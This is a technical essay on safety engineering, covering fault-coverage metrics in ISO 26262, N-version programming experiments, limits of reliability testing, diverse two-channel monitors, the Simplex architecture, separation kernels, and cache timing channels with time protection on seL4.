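Coverage often matters more than the monitor's own reliability. If the boiler's monitor could detect 99% of the controller's dangerous failures, the remaining 1% would cause 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the shared-cause floor. *In Compliance Magazine* gives a similar example, an electric power-steering system. A plausibility check covers 90% of the faults in the circuit that drives the steering motor, and a test at every start covers the relay that the check uses to cut the power. Single faults that the check cannot detect accounted for 99.98% of the calculated danger from that circuit, and combinations of two faults for the other 0.02%. An extra layer that detected some of the missed faults would help there, but one that monitored the existing check would make little difference.

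ISO 26262 has a separate score for hidden faults, called the latent-fault metric. To calculate it, the designer adds up the failure rates of all safety-related hardware, removes the faults that can cause harm by themselves, and finds what share of the remainder is not latent. A companion score, the single-point fault metric, deals with the faults that can cause harm by themselves. The reference targets rise with the safety level:

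| Target | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous random hardware failures per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

The latent-fault target is required only at level D and recommended at levels B and C. The boiler with a 1% shared cause would just miss the car industry's hourly limit for level D, no matter how often someone tested its monitor.

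An example in the standard applies the metric to a watchdog. A microcontroller suffers clock faults at a rate of 100 per billion hours. A windowed watchdog catches 60% of them, leaving 40 that can cause harm directly. The watchdog fails 40 times per billion hours, and a start-up test finds 90% of those failures, so 4 stay latent. If these two parts were the whole system, 100 faults would remain after excluding the 40 directly harmful ones. Only 4 of those 100 would be latent, so the latent-fault metric would be 96%. Without the start-up test, all 40 watchdog failures would be latent and the metric would drop to 60%, just enough for level B.

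A protective part can also hide faults in the part it protects. In ISO's other example, a filter removes noise from a faulty component's signal so well that neither the system nor the driver detects the fault. Because the filter raises no alarm, 99.9 of the component's 100 noise faults per billion hours count as latent.

Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, found a related effect in a circuit that corrects memory errors. Coverage of latent faults in its purely diagnostic part rose from 40% to 89.5% when the circuit reported the single errors it corrected as well as the double errors it could not correct.

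The results also expose a weakness of the metric. A small memory buffer with error correction scored 76.6% for latent faults. Enlarging the buffer from 16 entries to 1,024 raised the score to 87.5%, enough for level C. The checking circuit had the same faults and coverage as before, but now made up a much smaller share of the whole. ISO 26262 offers an alternative that avoids this dilution by requiring each part whose faults could disable a safety mechanism to meet the coverage target by itself. Designers can use this option only where every such mechanism detects faults, which excludes the silent filter.

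ISO warns that the hourly targets have no absolute significance and are mainly useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. Cherfi, Leeman and colleagues (2014) objected in *Modeling automotive safety mechanisms* that the standard's calculations rest on fault trees or ad-hoc formulas whose completeness and validity are hard to check. They proposed Markov models, which track a system's state as its parts fail and recover.

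The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025) and is under revision. Voting on the third edition of the standard's hardware part closed on 13 November 2026. The main changes include new requirements for diagnostic functions and common-cause failures (IEC, 2026).

### Why the count normally stops at two faults

A fault in the watchdog's start-up test causes harm only if the watchdog later fails and the microcontroller fails too. That takes three independent faults, and ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, normally leaves such combinations out of its calculations. Under its hardware rules, faults that need more than one other fault to cause harm count as safe "unless shown to be relevant in the technical safety concept", the document that sets out how the system will meet its safety requirements. A designer therefore has to account for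 failures of the microcontroller and the watchdog, but usually not for failures of the watchdog's test.

Fault-injection tests have the same limit. Siemens' *It's not my fault!* describes how engineers insert one fault to trigger a safety mechanism and another in the mechanism itself to see whether it still works. They combine more than two faults only if the architecture gives them a reason to.

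The boiler example illustrates why the rule is usually reasonable. Suppose the monitor's automatic test circuit also fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody checks it during a service life of 10,000 hours. Its failure matters only if it happens before the monitor fails, because a working test circuit would reveal the monitor's failure. The probability that both have failed in that order after t hours is about (10⁻⁶ × t)² / 2, which averages 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over the boiler's life. Multiplying this by the controller's failure rate gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, a sixtieth of the shared-cause floor and the most that even a perfect test of the test circuit could remove.

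If the controller were much less reliable and failed once in 1,000 hours, the three-fault combination would contribute 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than the whole allowance for level D. The standard's exception covers such cases. It requires the analysis to include combinations of more than two faults when a very high failure rate or poor coverage forces the designer to provide two redundant safety mechanisms.

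Systems that have to keep working after a failure may also need more faults counted. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) examined a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. If one fails, the logic that chooses between them has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback. They checked this logic with a program that explores the system's possible states. To keep the number of states manageable, they included only the failure combinations that ISO 26262 requires. The method found failures that they believe other analyses would have missed.

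Once the BMW design is running on its fallback, one more failure can cause the loss of control that the two channels were meant to prevent. The car therefore prompts the driver to take over, and slows down if the driver doesn't respond. If a manufacturer wants a car to continue on its fallback for a significant time, ISO advises that it can be important to identify combinations of more than two faults, including faults already hidden in the fallback when the main system failed.

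## Independence between a system and its monitor

Shielding and separate power supplies can make hardware failures in the boiler's controller and monitor independent enough that their probabilities can be multiplied, but these measures don't protect against a design error that both devices share.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, reports that software faults shared by every identical copy are the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants. The established defence is design diversity, building the copies differently in the hope that their faults will differ too.

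In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, independently, at least two would fail on the same run about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separate programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways had two controlling signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

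### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested statistically whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a small anti-missile problem, which was to decide from a set of radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

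Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes when an angle is close to zero, so rounding can hide a real difference. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, but forgot that it can be either 0° or 180°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

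Voting still reduced failures, from about once in 1,400 cases for a single program to an average of once in 25,000 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, though, the groups would have failed only about once in a million cases.

The result angered supporters of the method, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They objected that students had written the programs casually, that 200 test cases were too few and that the problem was too small. They also pointed to a UCLA study that had used a stricter process and found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 cases only determined whether a program could enter the experiment,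 after the students had done their own testing. The stricter UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code but had not measured how often programs failed together, and faults that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input. Its specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

Their best answer came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's. The team that analysed the results, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

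A stronger objection is that a voter outputs a wrong answer only if the wrong answers match, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any case in which most versions failed. They replied that a system with no answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but in Gothenburg two different wrong answers would only have turned the lights red. The experiment may therefore overstate the danger for systems with a safe state.

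Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not call N-version programming useless. Because of its cost, it was long used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap, though models can make the same mistakes as one another, just as students do.

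### The limits of testing

A designer who can't assume independence might try to measure how often two versions fail together, but this would take too long at the low failure rates that critical systems need. A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

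Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

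Testing the versions separately and multiplying their failure rates doesn't avoid the problem, because multiplying requires evidence that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would expect a joint failure about once in ten billion hours, a thousand times less often than the true rate. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence in programs that fail fairly often, but they can't confirm it in programs that almost never fail.

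Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure when all we know is that it hasn't failed in testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first need a billion hours of failure-free testing.

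Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long run without failures.

A development team's past success is weak evidence too. If a method has produced a good enough system in all n attempts, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

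### A monitor that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary one contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of errors, so the system was allowed to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to be shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

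One of the engineers involved in assessing Sizewell B later helped to develop a way of calculating the reliability of such a pair. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. For A they use the probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand, pA. For B they use the probability that it is imperfect, pB, where "imperfect" means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The chance that both fail on the same demand is then at most pA × pB:

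1. The reactor stays on when it shouldn't only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so this requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. The chance of joint failure is then no more than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect from the day it enters service, whatever the demand. If pA and pB are known, A's failure today gives no information about which it is, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

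The third step doesn't work with two ordinary failure rates. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on one in ten hard demands and never on an easy one. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million. But if channel A has failed, the demand must be hard, so channel B has a one in ten chance of failing too. The joint failure rate is therefore one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, even if the two teams never communicated. An exact calculation would require knowing how strongly the difficulty of demands for one channel is correlated with their difficulty for the other, and engineers usually have no way to measure that.

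In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and a reason to doubt one estimate can also be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the reactor's requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability C to faults common to both channels, and assume that the system is certain to fail if such a fault exists. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

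In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 10⁻⁵, A fails on one demand in 1,000, and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the figures for A and B gives 10⁻⁵, and adding C brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If better evidence for B cut its chance of being imperfect to one in 10,000, the total would fall only to about 10⁻⁵, and further evidence would barely lower it. The total cannot fall below C, just as shared causes limited the reliability of the boiler's hardware. The value for C is deliberately cautious and matches the limit that guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends for claims about common-cause faults.

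### Putting a number on perfection

Tests that mirror real use can provide a figure for pA and support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. It is harder to estimate pB. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same process might have produced for the same problem, and taking pB to be the share that contain a critical fault.

Nobody can count those programs, so assessors judge from the evidence about the one that exists. They can consider how simple it is, whether a formal proof covers the program itself or only its design, and whether it has ever failed a test. A single failure during the final assessment ends the claim of perfection, and the developers have to replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby considered probabilities between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledged that nobody had experience in assessing them.

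By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a team would need a track record of 98 flawless channels in a row to justify a one in 100 chance that the next is imperfect. Most of the support for a claim of perfection must therefore come from the channel's simplicity and from proof. Even a valid proof that the channel meets its specification does not establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong.

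The method has the great advantage of working with such rough figures. If B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, which is a modest claim, the pair is a hundred times safer than A alone, leaving C aside. It would be easy to show by testing that B fails on fewer than one demand in 100, but that would not justify multiplying B's failure rate by A's.

### False alarms

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. The boiler's controller fails dangerously about once in eleven years. A monitor that reads the temperature every second takes about 360 million readings in that time, and it could shut off the heat by mistake after any of them.

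Littlewood and Rushby calculate the rate of missed failures by multiplying the main system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss one. They calculate the rate of false alarms by multiplying the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause them by the rate at which such a monitor would raise them. They add an allowance to both for shared parts such as sensors. A more reliable main system doesn't reduce false alarms, so the monitor may have to meet a stricter standard for them. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be good enough for missed failures, while false alarms with serious consequences could require one in a million, unless tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise them.

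On 12 May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, raised a false alarm while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

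Designers who suppress false alarms can also suppress real ones. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps between the tanks. The one in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

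Littlewood and Rushby would have designed the monitor to check how fuel was distributed among the tanks. This check would have detected the imbalance much earlier in the flight, and it seems unlikely to raise false alarms. They recommend deriving the monitored properties from the argument that the whole system is safe, because critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and the mistakes are often in those requirements.

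### The Simplex architecture

In a system that cannot safely shut down, such as an aircraft in flight, the monitor can hand control to a backup, as in the Simplex architecture. A complex main controller, which nobody has fully verified, normally runs the system. When a simple, verified monitor detects approaching danger, a switch transfers control to a simple, verified backup controller. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, summarises the reasoning that reliability depends less on having diverse components than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions.

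The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main controller is highly optimised, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. Littlewood and Rushby report that aviation guidelines also allow a system at level A, the strictest level, to combine a level C main channel with a level A monitor.

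Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance, and it is now often proposed for controllers that use machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and proof, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

The monitor, the switch and the backup together take the place of channel B, so an error in any of them can defeat the protection. They also need sound data. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software, which had no diverse backup, used a poor algorithm to filter spikes out of sensor readings. A Simplex monitor that received the same filtered readings as the main controller would also have acted on false data.

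### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor must switch to the backup before the system becomes unsafe, because the backup needs time and room to recover. Designers define the safe states, then identify a smaller set within them, the recovery region, from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe states. The monitor switches when the system reaches the boundary of the recovery region.

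Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground, and its backup controller can slow a descent by 5 metres per second every second. A drone descending at speed v then needs v² / (2 × 5) metres to level off, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second. If the monitor waited until the drone reached 30 metres before switching to the backup, a drone descending at that speed would level off at 20 metres.

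The monitor also has to allow for what the main controller might do before the next check. Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the main controller can increase the descent speed by at most 5 metres per second each second. In the worst case, a drone descending at 10 metres per second will drop another 1.025 metres before the next check and reach 10.5 metres per second. The backup then needs 11.025 metres to stop it. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup if the drone is below 42.05 metres. At 20 metres per second, the threshold is 74.05 metres. An alarm at a fixed height would come too late for a fast descent or needlessly early for a slow one.

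The calculation depends on a backup whose performance is known for certain. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that doesn't need the backup to be verified in advance, because it checks the backup's planned path while running. It accepts the main controller's next command only if a safe path would still be available afterwards, and otherwise follows the last path that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 fighters from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checking program and its model of how the aircraft moves.

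Extra margin in the switching condition protects against gusts and sensor errors, but it makes the backup take over more often, and the backup usually performs worse. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, identifies the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. A learned component may recognise obstacles much better than a simple monitor can, but designers normally forbid the monitor from using the component's output, because an error in that output could then mislead both. Bansal and colleagues derived formal conditions under which a monitor can use that output and keep its safety guarantee.

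## Separation kernels

A monitor often shares a processor with the software it monitors, as levels 1 and 2 of the E-Gas scheme do in a car engine. If both programs can write to the same memory, an error or an attack in one can corrupt the other. A separation kernel is an operating-system kernel whose only task is to prevent this. It divides the computer into partitions, each running its own software, and lets them affect each other only through permitted channels. Nothing monitors the kernel while it runs, so its designers try to make it small enough to verify beforehand.

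Rushby proposed separation kernels in 1981 to get rid of trusted processes such as the print program, which needed an exemption from the security kernel's rules. He began with a system in which each user has a private machine, connected by cable to a file server. There are no other cables, so users can pass information to one another only through the server. Only the server has to enforce the rules about who may read what, and it runs a single program that can be verified on its own.

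A print server can be added to the system with dedicated cables. It has to delete print files at every classification, so the file server provides that service only to the print server. Printing no longer requires breaking a general rule, and a verifier can specify exactly what the special service does.

Separate machines are expensive, so Rushby wanted one computer to imitate them. He argued that the shared computer keeps the security of the separate ones if a program cannot distinguish its partition from a private machine connected to the others by a few cables.

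### An encryption unit on one computer

In Rushby's main example, a unit connects computers that hold secret data to a public network and encrypts the data they send. A "red" component on the secret side receives messages as plain text and passes them to an encryption device. The device passes the encrypted text to a "black" component, which transmits it over the public network. Black also needs unencrypted header information for each message, such as the destination address, so a second channel, the bypass, carries this information from red to black.

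The bypass is dangerous because a faulty or hostile red component could send secret text through it, and red's software is too large and complex to verify. Rushby's solution was to put a fairly simple program called a censor in the bypass. The censor lets a message through only if it looks like a proper header.

Suppose red receives the message "convoy leaves at noon" for machine 17. It sends the text to the encryption device and the header "17, length 21" to the censor. The censor passes the header because both numbers are within the permitted range, but it would block the word "convoy". A hostile red component could still leak information by choosing among valid headers. If the censor accepts 64 different lengths, each header can carry six bits of secret text. Rounding every length up to one of four values would cut this to two bits. Rushby expected the censor to reduce such leaks to an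 acceptable level, not to eliminate them.

If the four components are in separate boxes, only the encryption device and the censor must be trusted to keep secret text off the public network. On a single computer, the kernel must also be trusted, because it replaces the boxes and cables. Rushby described a working kernel of this kind, the Secure User Environment (SUE), which the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer.

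The SUE gives each partition a fixed block of memory. Before a partition runs, the kernel sets the memory-management hardware so that the partition's programs can reach only their own block. Programs on a PDP-11 control devices by reading and writing particular addresses, so the same hardware can reserve each device for one partition. Direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory by itself, would bypass this protection. The SUE's designers banned it and used special-purpose hardware to make up for the lost speed.

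The partitions take turns on the processor in a fixed order. In the SUE, each partition runs until it voluntarily gives up the processor. Many later separation kernels instead interrupt each partition at the end of a fixed time slice.

When red's turn ends, its last values are still in the processor's registers, the small stores it uses for calculations. The kernel copies them to an area reserved for red, then overwrites the registers with the values that black had when its previous turn ended. If the kernel missed a register, black could read the data red left there.

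A channel is an area of memory that one partition can write and another can read. For outgoing messages, the encryption unit needs four: from red to the encryption device, from the device to black, from red to the censor, and from the censor to black. The designer fixes this list in advance.

The SUE did little else and occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data, a small fraction of the size of Honeywell's GCOS. It contained no rules about secrecy. If the unit's owners wanted headers to carry a priority level, they would have to change and re-verify the censor but could leave the kernel unchanged.

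A kernel with a built-in policy can make a system harder to verify if the system needs exceptions to that policy. The ACCAT Guard passed messages in both directions between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve every message going down. Its builders used KSOS, a security kernel that allowed information to flow only upwards. Sending messages down therefore required trusted processes that could bypass this rule, and verifying those processes took far more resources than planned.

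### What one partition can observe

A separation kernel should have a property called noninterference. According to a summary by SRI, whose researchers developed the theory, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

This is stricter than a ban on reading another partition's memory. Suppose a kernel allocates memory from a shared pool. When black requests a large block, the kernel grants it if red is idle but refuses if red has taken most of the pool. The kernel's response leaks information about red's activity, even though black has read none of red's memory. If each partition had a fixed block of memory, the response would not depend on what red was doing.

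Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, turned the idea into a condition on what one user of a shared machine can observe. Let i and j be two complete sets of inputs to the machine. Let own(i) be the part of i that comes from black, and seen(i) the sequence of outputs that black then sees. The condition is:

if own(i) = own(j), then seen(i) ≈ seen(j)

If somebody reruns the machine with the same inputs from the black partition and different inputs from the red one, black should see the same results. This condition has to hold for every partition.

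The sign ≈ is weaker than an equals sign and allows two kinds of difference. First, repeated values count once, because red's activity can change how long black waits for its next turn. For example, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 both become 1, 2, 3. Second, one sequence may stop early, since red might crash the machine or never give up the processor. Rushby regarded both as security flaws, but thought a simple kernel could not exclude them.

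The condition describes complete isolation, but the encryption unit needs channels between its partitions. Rushby proposed to "cut the wires" on paper. Suppose red writes to a memory area X and the censor reads it. The verifier renames X to X1 wherever red uses it and to X2 wherever the censor uses it, and does the same for the other permitted channels. If the partitions are then completely isolated, the original system had no other channels.

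Another approach puts the permitted channels into the definition. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) studies policies in which red may influence the censor and the censor may influence black, but red may not influence black directly.

### Proof of separability

Checking every possible sequence of outputs directly would be impractical, so Rushby looked for conditions on single steps. His method uses a function for each partition that takes the state of the whole computer and picks out the part belonging to that partition. Suppose red has a counter at 5 and black has one at 9. The state is (5, 9), red's part is 5 and black's part is 9. Now red adds one to its counter. Two conditions apply:

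1. Red's part must change exactly as it would on a private machine, from 5 to 6.
2. Black's part must not change.

A correct kernel produces (6, 9). A kernel that left a copy of red's result in black's memory would produce (6, 6) and fail the second condition.

Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Of the devices, only red's may change red's part, and the change may depend only on the device's activity and red's previous state. The output of red's devices and the next operation the computer performs for red may depend only on red's part.

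An older method, information flow analysis, labelled every variable with its owner and checked that red's operations used only red's variables. It rejected even a secure switch from red to black, because the kernel has to save red's registers and load black's in the same operation. Proof of separability accepts the operation because it checks the values each partition ends up with.

Rushby proved that conditions of this kind guarantee noninterference, as he defined it, for a simplified machine that receives all its input at the start. Real devices keep supplying input while the machine runs, and he had no equally simple definition of security for that case. He therefore asserted the adjusted conditions, relying on their similarity to the ones he had proved sufficient.

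In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a related property for the 8,830 lines of C code in a general-purpose kernel, also called seL4. Their proof builds on an earlier proof that the code matches its specification. Their condition also concerns a single step. It applies to any two states of the computer that are identical in everything partition p may observe, in the scheduler's data and, if the partition now running may send information to p, in that partition's data. After one step from each state, everything p may observe must still be identical.

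The proof took about 51 person-months and exposed several possible leaks. One arose because seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. A partition that deleted its own reference might be able to detect whether another partition still held one. To prevent this, the team kept a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, out of reach of all partitions, so that no partition ever deletes the last one. Device interrupts could also leak information, so the proof applies only if they are switched off and programs check their devices at intervals instead.

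### The protection profile and its withdrawal

Governments had begun to certify separation kernels before that proof existed. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a "protection profile" lists the requirements for one type of product. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate published the profile for separation kernels, the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, in 2007.

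Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system used in aircraft, was evaluated against the profile the following year. NIAP, the US body that oversees such evaluations, described the work in *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008). The company's automated tests covered every instruction and every branch in the code. A commercial laboratory examined the design and reran all the tests. An NSA team then attacked the system with its own tools and judged it resistant to highly capable attackers. The profile was so unusual that the laboratory had to develop many of its evaluation methods during the evaluation.

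The evidence included a machine-checked proof about information flow, but Murray and colleagues point out that the proof covered a handwritten model of the kernel. Only a careful informal argument connected the model to the code.

The evaluation also left a gap in its treatment of covert channels, which are routes for information that nobody intended as communication. NIAP assumed that any program able to use them would be trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk. In the encryption unit, that would mean trusting red to some degree, although Rushby's design was meant to leave that component untrusted. The kernel could close most covert channels and slow the others to any desired rate, but this reduced performance. Customers who wanted a specific limit needed further analysis, which Green Hills offered under contract.

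The 2008 result applied to one version of the software on one circuit card with one type of PowerPC processor. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) covers a newer version on the same card. Later that year, the NSA withdrew the profile. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with keeping certifications up to date, and with scalability, cost and complexity on commodity platforms.

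According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the NSA still called separation kernels a sound choice for critical systems and advised developers to keep consulting the profile. But it would no longer support certifying operating systems by themselves, and would instead look at the evidence for a whole system in its setting.

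A spokesman for SYSGO, which sells a rival system, told Aviation Today that, to his company's knowledge, nobody had maintained the old certificates since 2011, so newly discovered flaws remained in the certified products. Green Hills conceded that this was technically correct of the certified version but called it irrelevant. It said that nobody had published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178B, and that it gave customers updated code with evidence of the same standard. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, but it illustrates a limit of certification, which is that the evidence applies to a particular version and each change to the software or processor requires more.

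### Timing channels

A kernel can satisfy Rushby's conditions and still let red send secrets to black through timing. In a kernel like the SUE, red could keep the processor for one millisecond to send a 0 and two milliseconds to send a 1. If black has a clock, it receives one bit per turn. Fixed time slices make this harder, but in the 2013 version of seL4 a partition could still overrun its slice by calling the kernel just before the slice ended.

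Processor caches provide a faster channel. A cache is a small, quick memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and partitions that share a processor normally share its caches:

1. Black reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. Red takes its turn. To send a 1, it reads a lot of its own data, which pushes black's out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. Black reads its data again and measures the time. If the reads are slow, red sent a 1.

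One partition can leak data to another through the processor's cache without either touching the other's memory. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) measured such channels on an x86 processor and an Arm processor running seL4. Data still leaked when each partition had its own part of the cache, because both used the same copy of the kernel. The sender signalled by making one of three kernel calls or staying idle, and the receiver detected the traces the kernel's code left in the cache. This channel carried 395 bits per second, enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in a third of a second.

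The sender doesn't have to cooperate. In another test, a program decrypted a file on one processor core while a spy program on a second core monitored their shared cache. The spy program could detect each call to a squaring routine, and the gaps between calls were longer for a 1 in the secret key than for a 0.

### Time protection on seL4

Ge and colleagues added a set of defences called time protection to seL4. Where possible, it divides a cache between partitions by page colouring. A cache's design limits where it can store data from a given page of memory, and pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour". The kernel can keep partitions from competing by giving them pages of different colours. A cache of size S has S / (w × P) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of places that can hold any one piece of data. The x86 processor's 256 KiB second-level cache,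 with w = 8 and 4 KiB pages, has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its 32 KiB first-level data cache has only one colour, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to empty it between partitions' turns.

Emptying a cache takes longer if the previous partition changed a lot of data, so the delay can itself carry a message. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next partition. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory of that partition's colours. The copies still share a little data, which the kernel loads in the same way at every switch. The kernel also blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions, because one partition could otherwise set a timer to go off during another's turn.

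Ge and colleagues measured leaks in thousandths of a bit per symbol sent. Because random variation can look like a small leak, they also calculated how large a result could be without any real leak:

| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Explicable by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel code, x86 | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First-level data cache, x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache, x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
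| Time taken to empty caches, Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

The researchers treated leaks below one thousandth of a bit as negligible. The second-level cache on x86 still leaked, probably through the prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data the processor will need next. Switching off the prefetcher cut the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, slightly more than chance would explain.

The protection slowed the system only slightly. Changing partitions took about 30 microseconds on x86, compared with 271 if the kernel emptied every cache. In tests with an attacker sharing the processor, the worst slowdown was 5.5%, for a program confined to half the cache. Some programs ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

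These results don't cover partitions that run at the same time on different cores and deliberately signal through the memory bus, the shared path to main memory. When secrecy between cooperating programs mattered, Ge and colleagues avoided this channel by letting only one partition run at a time. They thought closing the channel was probably impossible on existing hardware.

Missing hardware support also limited the other defences. The x86 processor had no instruction for emptying only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to push out their contents by reading and jumping through blocks of memory as large as the caches, a method that relied on guesses about undocumented behaviour. Sison adds in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors in the group's tests lacked commands to clear many other internal stores, and sometimes could not switch them off.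 None of these processors had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time.

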